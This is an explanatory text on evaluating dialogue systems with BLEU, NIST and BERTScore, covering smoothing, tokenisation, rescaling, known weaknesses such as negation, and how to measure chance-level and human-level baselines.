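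## BLEU: word overlap with the real reply

BLEU compares each generated reply with what the person said at the same point by counting the n-grams the two share, whereas frequency and diversity scores treat each set of replies as a whole.

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002. They built it for machine translation, where collecting human ratings after every change to a system was too slow and expensive. They meant it to score whole test sets, preferably with several reference translations of each passage. Doddington (2002) tested it for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, on sets of 80 to 100 documents with two to eight references. BLEU scores closely tracked human ratings of translation systems, but tracked ratings of professional translators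 much less closely. A dialogue evaluator usually has one reference per context and many replies of only a few words, and also faces the one-to-many problem.

### How to compute it

BLEU-4, the standard version, uses n-grams of one to four tokens. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each n, count the n-grams in the generated reply that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. This rule, called clipping, gives "yeah yeah yeah yeah" one match and not four if the reference contains a single "yeah". With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.
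2. Add up the matches over the whole test set, and divide by the total number of n-grams in the generated replies. The result is the precision pₙ.
3. Take the geometric mean of the precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP) if the generated replies are shorter in total than the references.

For a highest n of N, the formula is

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

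where c is the total length of the generated replies and r that of the references. If a context has several references, r uses the one closest in length to the reply. Without the penalty, a model could get perfect precision by writing one safe word. Replies that are too long need no separate penalty, because the extra words lower the precision. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but many papers multiply it by 100.

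### A worked example

Suppose someone asks "Have you ever been to Cornwall?" and the real reply is "yeah we went there last summer". The table shows the scores of four other replies, each treated as its own test set.

| Generated reply | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeah we went there in june | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| yeah we never went there last summer | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.49 |
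| yeah we went | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | no 4-grams | 0.37 | depends on the program |
| no i have never been | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0.82 | 0 |

For the first reply, the product of the four precisions is 0.067, and its fourth root is 0.51. The second reply means the opposite of the reference but scores almost as high, because one added word breaks only a few n-gram matches. The third has perfect precision for n-grams of up to three words, but it is half as long as the reference, so its brevity penalty and its BLEU-3 are both exp(1 − 6/3), or 0.37. The last reply is a good answer to the question but shares no words with the reference.

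The score also depends on the maximum n-gram length. The "june" reply gets 0.67 for BLEU-1, 0.63 for BLEU-2, 0.58 for BLEU-3 and 0.51 for BLEU-4, so "BLEU" without a number is ambiguous.

### Replies of one to three words

The geometric mean is 0 if any precision is 0, so a reply with no matching 4-gram gets a BLEU-4 of 0, no matter how many of its words match. This rarely matters for a large translation test set, where at least one 4-gram nearly always matches. But replies of fewer than four words, which are common in conversation, have no 4-grams.

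The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing rules. The first replaces a count of 0 matches with 0.1, and the second adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every n above 1.

Suppose the real reply is "oh really" and the model also writes "oh really". The precisions for words and bigrams are both 1, but the reply has no trigrams or 4-grams, and the program has to put something in their place. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, part of the Python toolkit NLTK, count a missing length as 0 matches out of 1. The two rules then give

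rule 1: (1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.32

rule 2: (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.71

The "june" reply scores 0.51 under the first rule and 0.60 under the second. So the choice of rule determines whether an exact copy of the real reply scores above or below a partial match.

The next table shows NLTK's BLEU scores for a reply that copies the reference word for word. The third rule, which the official NIST program uses, counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on.

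| Words in the reply | No smoothing | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program, applies the third rule by default but still gives a perfect copy of one to three words a score of 0, because its code (in *bleu.py*) stops at the first n for which the reply has no n-grams and leaves the remaining precisions at 0. Its "effective order" option leaves out the missing lengths, so a perfect copy scores 1. The option is off by default, though SacreBLEU prints a warning that recommends it for single sentences. The same rule can also give different scores in different programs. For a copied "yeah", the second rule gives 0.59 in NLTK and 1 in SacreBLEU, which turns 0 matches out of 0 into 1 out of 1.

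In Chen and Cherry's translation tests, using any smoothing mattered more than which rule they chose. On translations into English, agreement between sentence scores and human preferences (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236 with the seven rules. Most of the translated sentences were far longer than a backchannel, so the choice of rule probably matters more in dialogue. One rule they proposed was meant to prevent inflated scores for short texts, but its formula divides by the logarithm of the text's length, which is 0 for a single word.

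### Whole test sets and single replies

Papineni and colleagues added up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, which gives *corpus-level* BLEU. Many evaluators instead score each reply and average the results, which gives *sentence-level* BLEU. The two scores can be very different for conversation.

Suppose a test set has ten contexts, and the model writes the "june" reply in one and "yeah" in the other nine. The table compares the results if the person also said "yeah" in those nine contexts with the results if the person said "no" in all of them.

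| Method | Person said "yeah" | Person said "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus-level, SacreBLEU | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Corpus-level, NLTK | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Sentence average, no smoothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sentence average, rule 2 in NLTK | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Sentence average, effective order in SacreBLEU | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A model that matches the real reply exactly nine times out of ten scores anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on how BLEU is computed. In SacreBLEU's corpus-level score, the one long reply supplies every bigram, trigram and 4-gram, so the nine short ones affect only p₁. Getting all nine wrong lowers the score by only 0.14. NLTK's corpus-level score is lower because it counts a nonexistent bigram, trigram and 4-gram for each "yeah", and these never match.

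Corpus-level BLEU also adds up the lengths of all the generated replies, and of all the references, before it applies the brevity penalty, so a model that always writes six words gets no penalty against references that alternate between one word and eleven.

### Tokens, capitals and references

BLEU compares strings of characters, so the score depends on how the evaluator has split and cleaned the text. Suppose the transcript of the real reply is "Yeah, we went there last summer." and the model writes "yeah we went there last summer". If a program splits the text only at spaces, "Yeah," and "yeah" are different tokens, and so are "summer." and "summer". BLEU-4 is then 0.51, the same as for the reply about June. Speech transcripts and model outputs often differ in punctuation and capitals, so this can affect every reply in a test.

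Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured such effects in translation. He scored the output of one system for each of twelve language pairs, changing only how he split the output and the references into tokens. The gap between the lowest and highest scores averaged about 1 point out of 100. For German to English it was 1.8, from 31.2 to 33.0, and ignoring capitalization raised the higher score to 34.2. By comparison, a longer context raised T5-small's BLEU-2 on DailyDialog by 0.75 points in Wen and colleagues' tests. The sizes may not carry over, since dialogue scores are much lower than translation scores, but an accidental difference in scoring can easily produce a gain of this size.

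Some older systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced rare words with a placeholder. If the evaluator does the same to the references, a placeholder in the output can match any placeholder in the references. In Post's test, this mistake raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. A second reference also raises the score, because the output has more n-grams to match. One English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

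As a remedy, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a scoring program that does the tokenising itself so that researchers never touch the references. NLTK instead expects text that the user has already split into tokens.

### What a paper should report

Researchers often leave these choices out. Post looked at seven influential translation papers and could not tell which version of BLEU four of them had used, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues examined 102 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 63.6% of those that used BLEU still gave no details of the implementation. Missing details matter most when researchers compare their scores with published ones. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers,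 found that translation researchers often copied BLEU scores from earlier papers without knowing how the text had been tokenised. In the review's own test, a common combination of punctuation clean-up and tokenising raised scores by several points.

SacreBLEU prints a signature, a line of abbreviations that records most of the settings. The example in its documentation stands for one reference, capitals kept, effective order off, the standard "13a" tokeniser, the third smoothing rule and SacreBLEU version 2.0.0. Two SacreBLEU scores are comparable if they have the same signature and test set, but the signature doesn't record the maximum n-gram length or whether the score is corpus-level or a sentence average.

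A dialogue paper should therefore state:

- the program and its version, or the full signature
- whether the score is corpus-level or an average over replies
- the highest n
- the smoothing rule, and what happens to replies with fewer than n tokens
- the number of references per context
- the tokeniser, and any changes to capitals, punctuation or fillers
- the share of replies shorter than four tokens

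Few dialogue papers need to report a smoothing rule for any other score, but without it readers cannot judge how much of a sentence-level BLEU result comes from smoothing. A paper should also say what it takes BLEU to measure. Schmidtová and colleagues found no reason given for 76.9% of the automatic metrics in their sample. In a claim about human-likeness, BLEU should be described as overlap with what one person said, which is a form of reply match.

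### Common phrases and the NIST score

BLEU gives every matching n-gram the same weight. A match on "i don't know" counts as much as a match on "last summer in cornwall", though the first phrase would fit far more contexts.

BLEU's geometric mean can reward stock phrases. Doubling any one n-gram precision raises the score by the same factor, whether the n-grams are short or long. Long matches are rare in conversation, and most of those that occur by chance are stock phrases, so a few of them can raise the score substantially. Suppose two models each write 100 three-word replies and have the same precision for single words and bigrams. One model matches the reference on one trigram, and the other, which often writes "i don't know", matches on six. The second model's BLEU-3 is 1.8 times as high (the cube root of 6). If the references are longer, the brevity penalty can offset much of the gain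 from short stock phrases, but a model can avoid the penalty by writing longer ones.

Doddington designed the NIST score partly to correct this. It gives each n-gram a weight according to how much information its last word adds:

Info(w₁ … wₙ) = log₂(count of w₁ … wₙ₋₁ / count of w₁ … wₙ)

The counts come from the references, and for a single word the numerator is the total number of words. Suppose the references contain 10,000 words, including "yeah" 200 times and "summer" twice. A match on "yeah" is worth log₂(10,000/200), or 5.6, and a match on "summer" is worth 12.3. If "don't" occurs 100 times and "know" follows it 50 times, the bigram "don't know" is worth 1. If "last" occurs 16 times and "summer" follows it once, "last summer" is worth 4.

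The score is

NIST = BP × Σₙ (total weight of the matching n-grams / number of n-grams in the output)

where n runs from 1 to 5. The results for each n are added together, not multiplied, so a reply without 4-grams still gets credit for its words. A copied "yeah" scores 5.6 with no smoothing. The score has no fixed maximum, however, and a copied "summer" would score 12.3, so NIST scores are comparable only on the same references.

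Doddington also changed the brevity penalty so that small differences in length matter less. He set it to 0.5 when the output is two-thirds as long as the references. If a reply has five words and the reference has six, the score is multiplied by 0.87, compared with 0.82 in BLEU. If the reply has only three words, the score is multiplied by 0.13, compared with 0.37 in BLEU, so the NIST score penalizes replies that are much too short more heavily.

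The weights are reliable only if the references contain enough text. If "cornwall" occurs once in the references and the next word is "last", the bigram "cornwall last" has a weight of log₂(1/1) = 0, so matching it adds nothing to the score. In Doddington's translation tests, weighting improved the scores for single words, made little difference for bigrams and worsened the scores for longer n-grams. He suspected that he had too little text to estimate the weights. Dialogue test sets with one short reference per context are likely to have the same problem.

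### How often dialogue researchers still use BLEU

BLEU remains standard in dialogue research despite these problems. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About a quarter of the papers were on dialogue, and BLEU was the most common automatic metric in that group. Distinct-n was the metric most characteristic of dialogue, appearing much more often there than in papers on other tasks. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of translation papers and about 31% of all the others, a figure calculated from the survey's ratio.

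Researchers have mostly added new evaluation methods alongside BLEU. The share of papers that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with automatic metrics stayed near 95%. Yang and colleagues call the persistence of overlap scores "metric inertia" and attribute it partly to datasets that supply a single reference for each item, which makes overlap the easiest measure to compute. They advise researchers to treat BLEU as a secondary baseline for open-ended text and add a metric that compares meaning.

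The survey's dialogue category covers many kinds of paper, and BLEU suits some better than others. Some systems turn a structured instruction, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into a sentence for a booking assistant to say. The instruction fixes most of the content, as the source text does in translation. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, describe BLEU as almost universal in this kind of work and use it on four datasets. Even there, they found that metrics of meaning captured sentence quality more accurately than BLEU. The case for BLEU is even weaker in open conversation.

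## BERTScore: similarity of word embeddings to the real reply

BLEU gives no credit for saying the same thing in different words. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means nearly the same as the reference. BERTScore compares the embeddings of words rather than the words themselves, so "imported" can match "foreign". It is now one of the most common scores for generated text. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 44% of recent summarisation papers, second only to ROUGE, which measures word overlap as BLEU does.

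### From words to similarities

An encoder is a model that turns a text into contextual embeddings, one for each token. BERT, which gave the metric its name, is an encoder, and RoBERTa is a later model of the same kind. BERTScore compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in a and b, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

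BERTScore has five steps:

1. Split the generated reply and the reference into tokens, and run each text through the encoder separately.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every token in the reply and every token in the reference.
3. For each token in the reply, take its highest similarity to any token in the reference. The average of these values is the precision P.
4. For each token in the reference, take its highest similarity to any token in the reply. The average is the recall R.
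5. Combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the model writes "yeah sure" where the person said "uh-huh of course". The similarities in the table are invented, and "uh-huh" counts as one token.

| | uh-huh | of | course | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeah | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| sure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |

Precision is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, recall is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.53, and F1 is 0.61. BLEU would give this reply 0 without smoothing.

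Precision falls when the reply contains something the reference lacks. Recall falls when the reply leaves out something in the reference, so BERTScore needs no brevity penalty. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which combines precision and recall, as the most reliable of the three for translation.

In the example, both "yeah" and "sure" matched "uh-huh". BERTScore allows this because it has no clipping rule like BLEU's, so a reply of "yeah yeah yeah yeah" could score very high against a single "yeah". Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that finds the best overall matching between the two texts, but it did not consistently improve results on translations.

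### Weighting by rarity

The basic score gives every token the same weight. An optional version gives rare tokens more weight, using the inverse document frequency (idf). If a token w occurs in m of the M references in the test set, then

idf(w) = −ln(m / M)

and precision and recall become weighted averages. Suppose there are 1,000 references, of which 100 contain "uh-huh", 200 contain "of" and 20 contain "course". The weights are 2.3, 1.6 and 3.9, and recall in the example rises slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55.

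Weighting rare words more heavily helped with image captions in Zhang and colleagues' tests but made little difference for translations. It is a doubtful choice for telephone calls, because backchannels are so common that they would get low weights. It has no effect on one-word replies, because the single weight cancels out.

### Why raw scores are high and close together

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values usually lie near the top of that range, even for unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because of how encoders arrange their embeddings. Suppose each embedding consists of a part shared by all words and a part specific to that word. If the shared part makes up 80% of the squared length, two words whose specific parts are orthogonal still have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

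Taking the highest similarity for each token raises the score further. The six similarities in the example average 0.48, but F1 is 0.61. Each token has more possible matches in a longer text, so the effect grows with length.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the score against a baseline b:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences from web pages, computed separately for each language and encoder. A rescaled score of 0 therefore means the two texts are no more alike than two random sentences, and scores below 0 are possible. With an invented baseline of 0.4, the F1 in the example falls from 0.61 to 0.34.

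Actual baselines can be much higher. *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the PyPI page for the metric's software, gives an example in which the same English files score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. These scores imply a baseline of about 0.83, so nearly all meaningful differences fit between 0.83 and 1, and a raw difference of 0.01 becomes 0.06 after rescaling. According to the software's release notes, copied on PyUp, rescaling was added because good and bad texts got very similar raw scores with RoBERTa.

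Rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not change the ranking of models. Its zero point is the average score of random pairs of written web sentences, and random pairs of short spoken replies may have a different average.

### Encoder, layer and language

An encoder computes embeddings in a series of layers, each revising the output of the one before. BERTScore can use any layer, and the choice affects the results. For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. This layer was usually in the middle or somewhat later, such as layer 9 of 12 for the basic BERT and 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, but it was layer 7 of 24 for XLNet-large. Agreement dropped sharply in the last layers. Because they chose the layers using translations, a different layer might be better for conversation.

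Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the recommended layer to score answers to Reddit questions. The raw scores were only one to three points out of 100 higher than those of mismatched answers.

Raw scores depend on the language because the software uses RoBERTa-large for English, a Chinese version of BERT for Chinese and a multilingual BERT for most other languages. Zhang and colleagues report a raw score of 0.867 and a rescaled score of 0.656 for a system that translates into German, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. A raw score of 0.80 would therefore be about halfway between the baseline and a perfect score in German, but below the baseline for random pairs in English.

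BERTScore may not work at all with some encoders for a given language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether it could separate valid generated text from deliberate noise in several languages. Depending on the encoder, it could do no better than random guessing.

Rescaling removes only some of these differences, because the kind of text also affects the scores. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) used the same encoder and rescaling on two sets of German-to-English translations. Pairs of correct translations of the same sentence averaged 0.815 in one set and 0.587 in the other, probably because the translations in the second set differed more in style. Two models' BERTScores are comparable only if they come from the same set-up and test data.

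The BERTScore software prints a code that records the encoder, the layer, whether the score uses idf weights, the version, and whether the score is rescaled. A dialogue paper should report this code, as it would report the SacreBLEU signature for BLEU, and say whether the score is precision, recall or F1. It should also describe any changes to punctuation and fillers, which the code doesn't record.

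### Negation

A reply can mean the opposite of the reference and still get a high BERTScore. The reply "yeah we never went there last summer" contains every word of the reference "yeah we went there last summer". If each of those six words has a similarity of 0.97 to its match and "never" has a best match of 0.85 (invented figures), F1 is 0.96. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 lowers it to 0.77. The same reply has a BLEU-4 of 0.49.

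The encoder is part of the problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test in which BERT had to fill in the category that a thing belongs to. BERT gave the same correct category whether or not the sentence contained "not". The paper also describes earlier tests in which metrics' scores fell after other kinds of change but stayed relatively high after negation.

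Kim, Park and Kim (2026) made the most direct measurement in *REBEAL*, a benchmark of how errors in the reference affect translation metrics. They kept each translation fixed, changed its reference in one of seven ways, and compared the scores. The test used 705 passages of at least ten words in each language (German, Chinese and Korean) and a multilingual encoder, without rescaling. The table shows six of the seven changes.

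| Change to the reference | Average change in BERTScore | Passages where the altered reference scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Parts left in the source language | −0.100 | 0% |
| Scrambled or missing letters | −0.094 | 0% |
| A neighbouring sentence in its place | −0.066 | 4% |
| A neighbouring sentence added | −0.023 | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | −0.011 | 5% |
| Names replaced with other names | +0.037 | 95% |

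Reversing the meaning lowered the score only a sixth as much as replacing the reference with a different sentence. The score fell in about 95% of cases, so BERTScore usually ranked the two versions correctly, but by a very small margin. Spelling errors lowered the score far more than negation did, though they also altered much more of the reference (30% to 90%). Unusual spellings in a transcript, such as "uhm" for "um", could therefore affect a dialogue score more than a change of meaning does.

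In longer texts, the effect of negation on BERTScore can disappear. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical reviews from the original studies or from versions that stated the opposite. The average BERTScore was between 0.835 and 0.855 with the correct evidence and between 0.840 and 0.845 with the negated evidence. Four of the six model set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated evidence, though the differences were no larger than the statistical error.

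Antonyms are difficult for a similar reason. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, so their embeddings tend to be alike.

### Names and numbers

In REBEAL, the score rose when the reference named the wrong person or place, which looks worse than the result for negation but is probably not due to the names alone. A much simpler metric that counts shared sequences of characters rose by 43 points out of 100 after the same change, and replacing a name should not make two texts share far more characters. A language model wrote the altered references, so they may have differed from the originals in other ways.

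Other evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that wrong names and numbers lower BERTScore only slightly. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. A translation that said "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" ranked 413th by human ratings but 135th by BERTScore. Another that said job seekers lacked "English" instead of "German" ranked 558th and 131st. The opposite error also occurred. People ranked a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st because the reference gave the height in feet and inches.

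*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for small harmful edits that leave the score high. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. Because the search looked for weak points, it shows that such errors can leave the score high but not how often they do. General rules based on the successful edits worked on only some of the texts.

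### Function words and near-copies

Hanna and Bojar ran three tests of whether BERTScore ranks correct texts above incorrect ones. The first used German sentences, each with two correct English translations and one or two incorrect ones. A metric passed an item if it scored the two correct translations as more similar to each other than to any incorrect one. BERTScore passed 75.5% of the items. BLEU passed 36.2%, about what guessing would achieve, since 71% of the items had two incorrect translations.

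BERTScore passed every item with an ambiguous word but only 42.9% of those that tested function words, such as "you" and "or". For example, "You're crazy, right?" is a good alternative to "You're crazy, aren't you?", but "You're crazy, or?" is not. This is worrying for dialogue, where meaning often depends on small words and question tags. However, some categories had as few as five items, so the figures for single categories are rough.

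The second test used machine translations with errors. Each had two correct versions, an independent translation and a corrected copy of the machine's output. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected copy above the faulty original in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. With the corrected copy as the reference, the faulty original shared most of its words with the reference, and BERTScore ranked the independent translation above it in only 44% to 50% of cases for most types of error. BLEU did so in fewer than 13%.

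The third test used essays by learners of English, with corrections by several annotators. Sentences with more remaining errors got lower scores on average, as they should, but the differences were small. Sentences with five errors averaged 0.812, and their fully corrected versions averaged 0.821.

Very frequent function words can also have too much influence on the total. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) scored image captions that lacked the article "a". BLEU fell by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%, although the meaning had hardly changed, and the drop was larger than for captions that lacked "people". Regularly leaving out a function word can therefore lower the score a lot, even though a single wrong one in a sentence may barely affect it.

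BERTScore handles word order better than BLEU does. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 667 pairs of questions, some of which differ in meaning because words are swapped, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore's F1 got 0.685 and BLEU got 0.527. On ordinary question pairs, BERTScore's F1 got 0.761 and BLEU got 0.707.

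### One-word replies

Most of these tests used full written sentences, and short spoken replies raise further problems. The encoder processes the reply without the preceding conversation, so a one-word reply has no neighbouring words to influence its embedding. "Yeah" gets the same embedding whether it answers a question, shows that someone is listening or expresses doubt. If the reply and the reference are both single tokens, precision, recall and F1 all equal the cosine similarity between their embeddings, so a given pair of words gets the same score in every conversation.

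"Yeah" and "no" occur in similar places, often at the start of an answer, so their embeddings are probably similar. A model that says "no" where the person said "yeah" has given the opposite answer, but its BERTScore may be only slightly lower than if it had said "yes". None of these studies measured this, but evaluators can check it for their own encoder by scoring a few dozen pairs of common short replies.

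Punctuation can hide the difference further. In "Yeah." and "No.", the full stop is a token too. With invented similarities of 0.90 for the words and 0.98 for the full stops, F1 is 0.94. Splitting "uh-huh" into several pieces has a similar effect, because each piece counts as much as a whole word.

Short, common replies can also get respectable scores even when they are wrong. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of programs that reconstruct language from brain recordings, found that fixed outputs unrelated to the recordings still had considerable BERTScores. It attributes this partly to short, repetitive or very common phrases, which somewhat resemble many references. A dialogue model that always answers "yeah, I know" could benefit in the same way.

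### Paraphrases and different replies

BERTScore largely solves the problem of paraphrase. One of the 560 translations had "According to Hungarian view" where the reference had "According to opinion in Hungary". Ranked by closeness to the reference, it came 23rd according to people, 96th according to BERTScore and 465th according to BLEU. In dialogue, BERTScore would similarly give credit to "what time did they break in?" when the reference is "When was the break-in?".

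"Was anything stolen?" would score much lower, although it is just as good a reply to news of a burglary. The lower score is appropriate for a metric of similarity to the reference, because the reply asks about something else. BERTScore can match replies that have roughly the same meaning as the reference but different words, but the one-to-many problem concerns replies with different meanings. A different but suitable reply may even score below a near-copy that contradicts the reference, as in the "never went there" example.

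The calculation also leaves out the context, so it cannot reward a reply for suiting the conversation. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) uses 34 types of change to test 25 metrics on six tasks, including dialogue. In some dialogue changes, a speaker contradicts an earlier statement, repeats an earlier turn or answers a booking request with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" People can recognise the first two faults only by reading the earlier turns. For several of the 34 changes, the metrics' scores did not agree with people's ratings.

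## Reading a reference score: chance level, human level and extra references

A low BLEU-4, such as 6 out of 100, or a high BERTScore, such as 85, doesn't mean much on its own. Replies unrelated to the context still score above zero, and one person's reply usually scores far below 100 against another's. An evaluator therefore also needs the *chance level*, which is the score a model's replies get when paired with the wrong contexts, and the *human level*, which is the score a second person's reply gets against the same references. Both should come from the same test as the original score.

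### Measuring the chance level

To find the chance level, an evaluator keeps the model's replies and shuffles them among the contexts:

1. Score each reply against the reference for its own context.
2. Reorder the replies at random so that none keeps its own context. Mathematicians call such a reordering a derangement.
3. Score the reordered replies with the same program and settings.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

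The shuffled set contains the same replies as the original, so length, vocabulary and style are unchanged. Any drop in the average score after shuffling must come from breaking the link between replies and contexts. Each model needs its own chance level, because a model that writes long replies full of common words will match more references by accident.

In the phone listener example, the context gives little information about the reply. The model that always replies "uh-huh" matches the real reply 50% of the time, both before and after any shuffle. The model that draws its replies in the human proportions matches about 38% of the time before and after. Both are exactly at their own chance level, and the first model scores higher only because "uh-huh" is so common.

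A score above the chance level shows that replies are related to their contexts, but the relation may be only a shared topic. After a report of a burglary, "Burglary is no big deal" would probably score higher than most shuffled replies. Shuffling only among conversations on similar topics gives a stricter test.

### RECOM: chance level on Reddit questions

Krishnappa and colleagues measured chance levels for several scores. They collected questions posted on Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025, after the training data of all the models ended. They drew 15,000 at random from the 25,000 posts with the most replies and comments, then dropped every question that any model had declined to answer, which left 11,528.

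Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. Every direct human reply to a question served as a reference. Questions had a median of 14 replies and a mean of 56. Each answer's BLEU score and BERTScore are its highest against any single reply. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Score | Range across the five models | Chance level (average) |
|---|---|---|
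| BLEU-1 | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| BLEU-4 | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.5 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8 to 26.6 | 13.8 |

The raw BERTScores look high, but mismatched answers score almost as well. Rescaling makes the gap easier to see, at 6 to 13 points. The chance level is still above 0 after rescaling, because 0 is the average score for random pairs of web sentences, while each answer here is scored by its best match among many replies.

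Krishnappa and colleagues also tested whether each score differed between the models. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which makes results on different scales comparable. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large. BERTScore precision separated the models best, with a d of 0.63 between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. For BLEU-1, no pair of models reached a d of 0.14.

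The lead of BERTScore precision turned out to depend on how much the models wrote.

| Model | Words per answer | BERTScore precision, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 | 86.70 |
| Falcon3 10B | 15.1 | 86.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 85.24 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 84.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 84.79 |

The averages drop almost exactly linearly, by about 0.09 points for each extra word, because precision averages the best match of every token in the answer. A single human reply may match every word of a short answer, but a longer answer nearly always includes words that no single reply matches.

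To control for length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one line to all 57,640 answers,

predicted score = a + b × number of words

and compared the models on what was left after subtracting the prediction. The largest d for BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09, and for F1 from 0.53 to 0.11. The control does not flatten every score. The largest d for MoverScore, another measure that compares word embeddings, fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

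This control can remove too much. If a model's answers were both shorter and better, fitting one line to all the models would count part of the quality difference as an effect of length. It is safer to estimate b from long and short answers by the same model, then use that value to adjust the comparison between models. Here the averages follow length so closely that quality is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

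Length cannot explain why real answers score higher than shuffled ones, since both sets contain the same answers. The score that best separated real from shuffled answers was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole answer and the whole reply. Averaged over all the replies to a question, it was 28.6 to 29.2 for the five models against a chance level of 4.7, a d of about 2. For BERTScore precision the d was about 0.8. But cosine similarity hardly distinguished the models from one another (d below 0.1). Krishnappa and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the encoders behind it learn to put all texts on one topic close together, which would also bring the models' answers close together.

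RECOM consists of opinion answers to single questions, not conversation, and its threads are unusually popular. It also has no human ratings. Three language models served as judges on 1,000 of the questions, and they separated real answers from shuffled ones very clearly (d of 2.0 to 3.5). Their ratings of how well the answers reflected the human replies barely differed between the five models (d of at most 0.16). The five models may be about equally good, in which case failing to separate them is not a flaw in a score. Krishnappa and colleagues report no human level either, though they had enough replies per question to hold one out and score it.

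### Measuring the human level

Measuring the human level requires at least two human replies to the same context. The evaluator sets one aside and scores both it and the model's reply against the rest. If the model had five references and the person only four, the model would have an extra chance of a match. With enough replies, the evaluator can hold out each one in turn and average the scores, which gives a steadier estimate.

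Human-level scores can be low even when the task fixes much of the content. *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same document against each other on three datasets. The average ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, was between 25 and 29 out of 100. People's replies in conversation should overlap even less, since a conversation constrains the reply less than a document constrains its summary.

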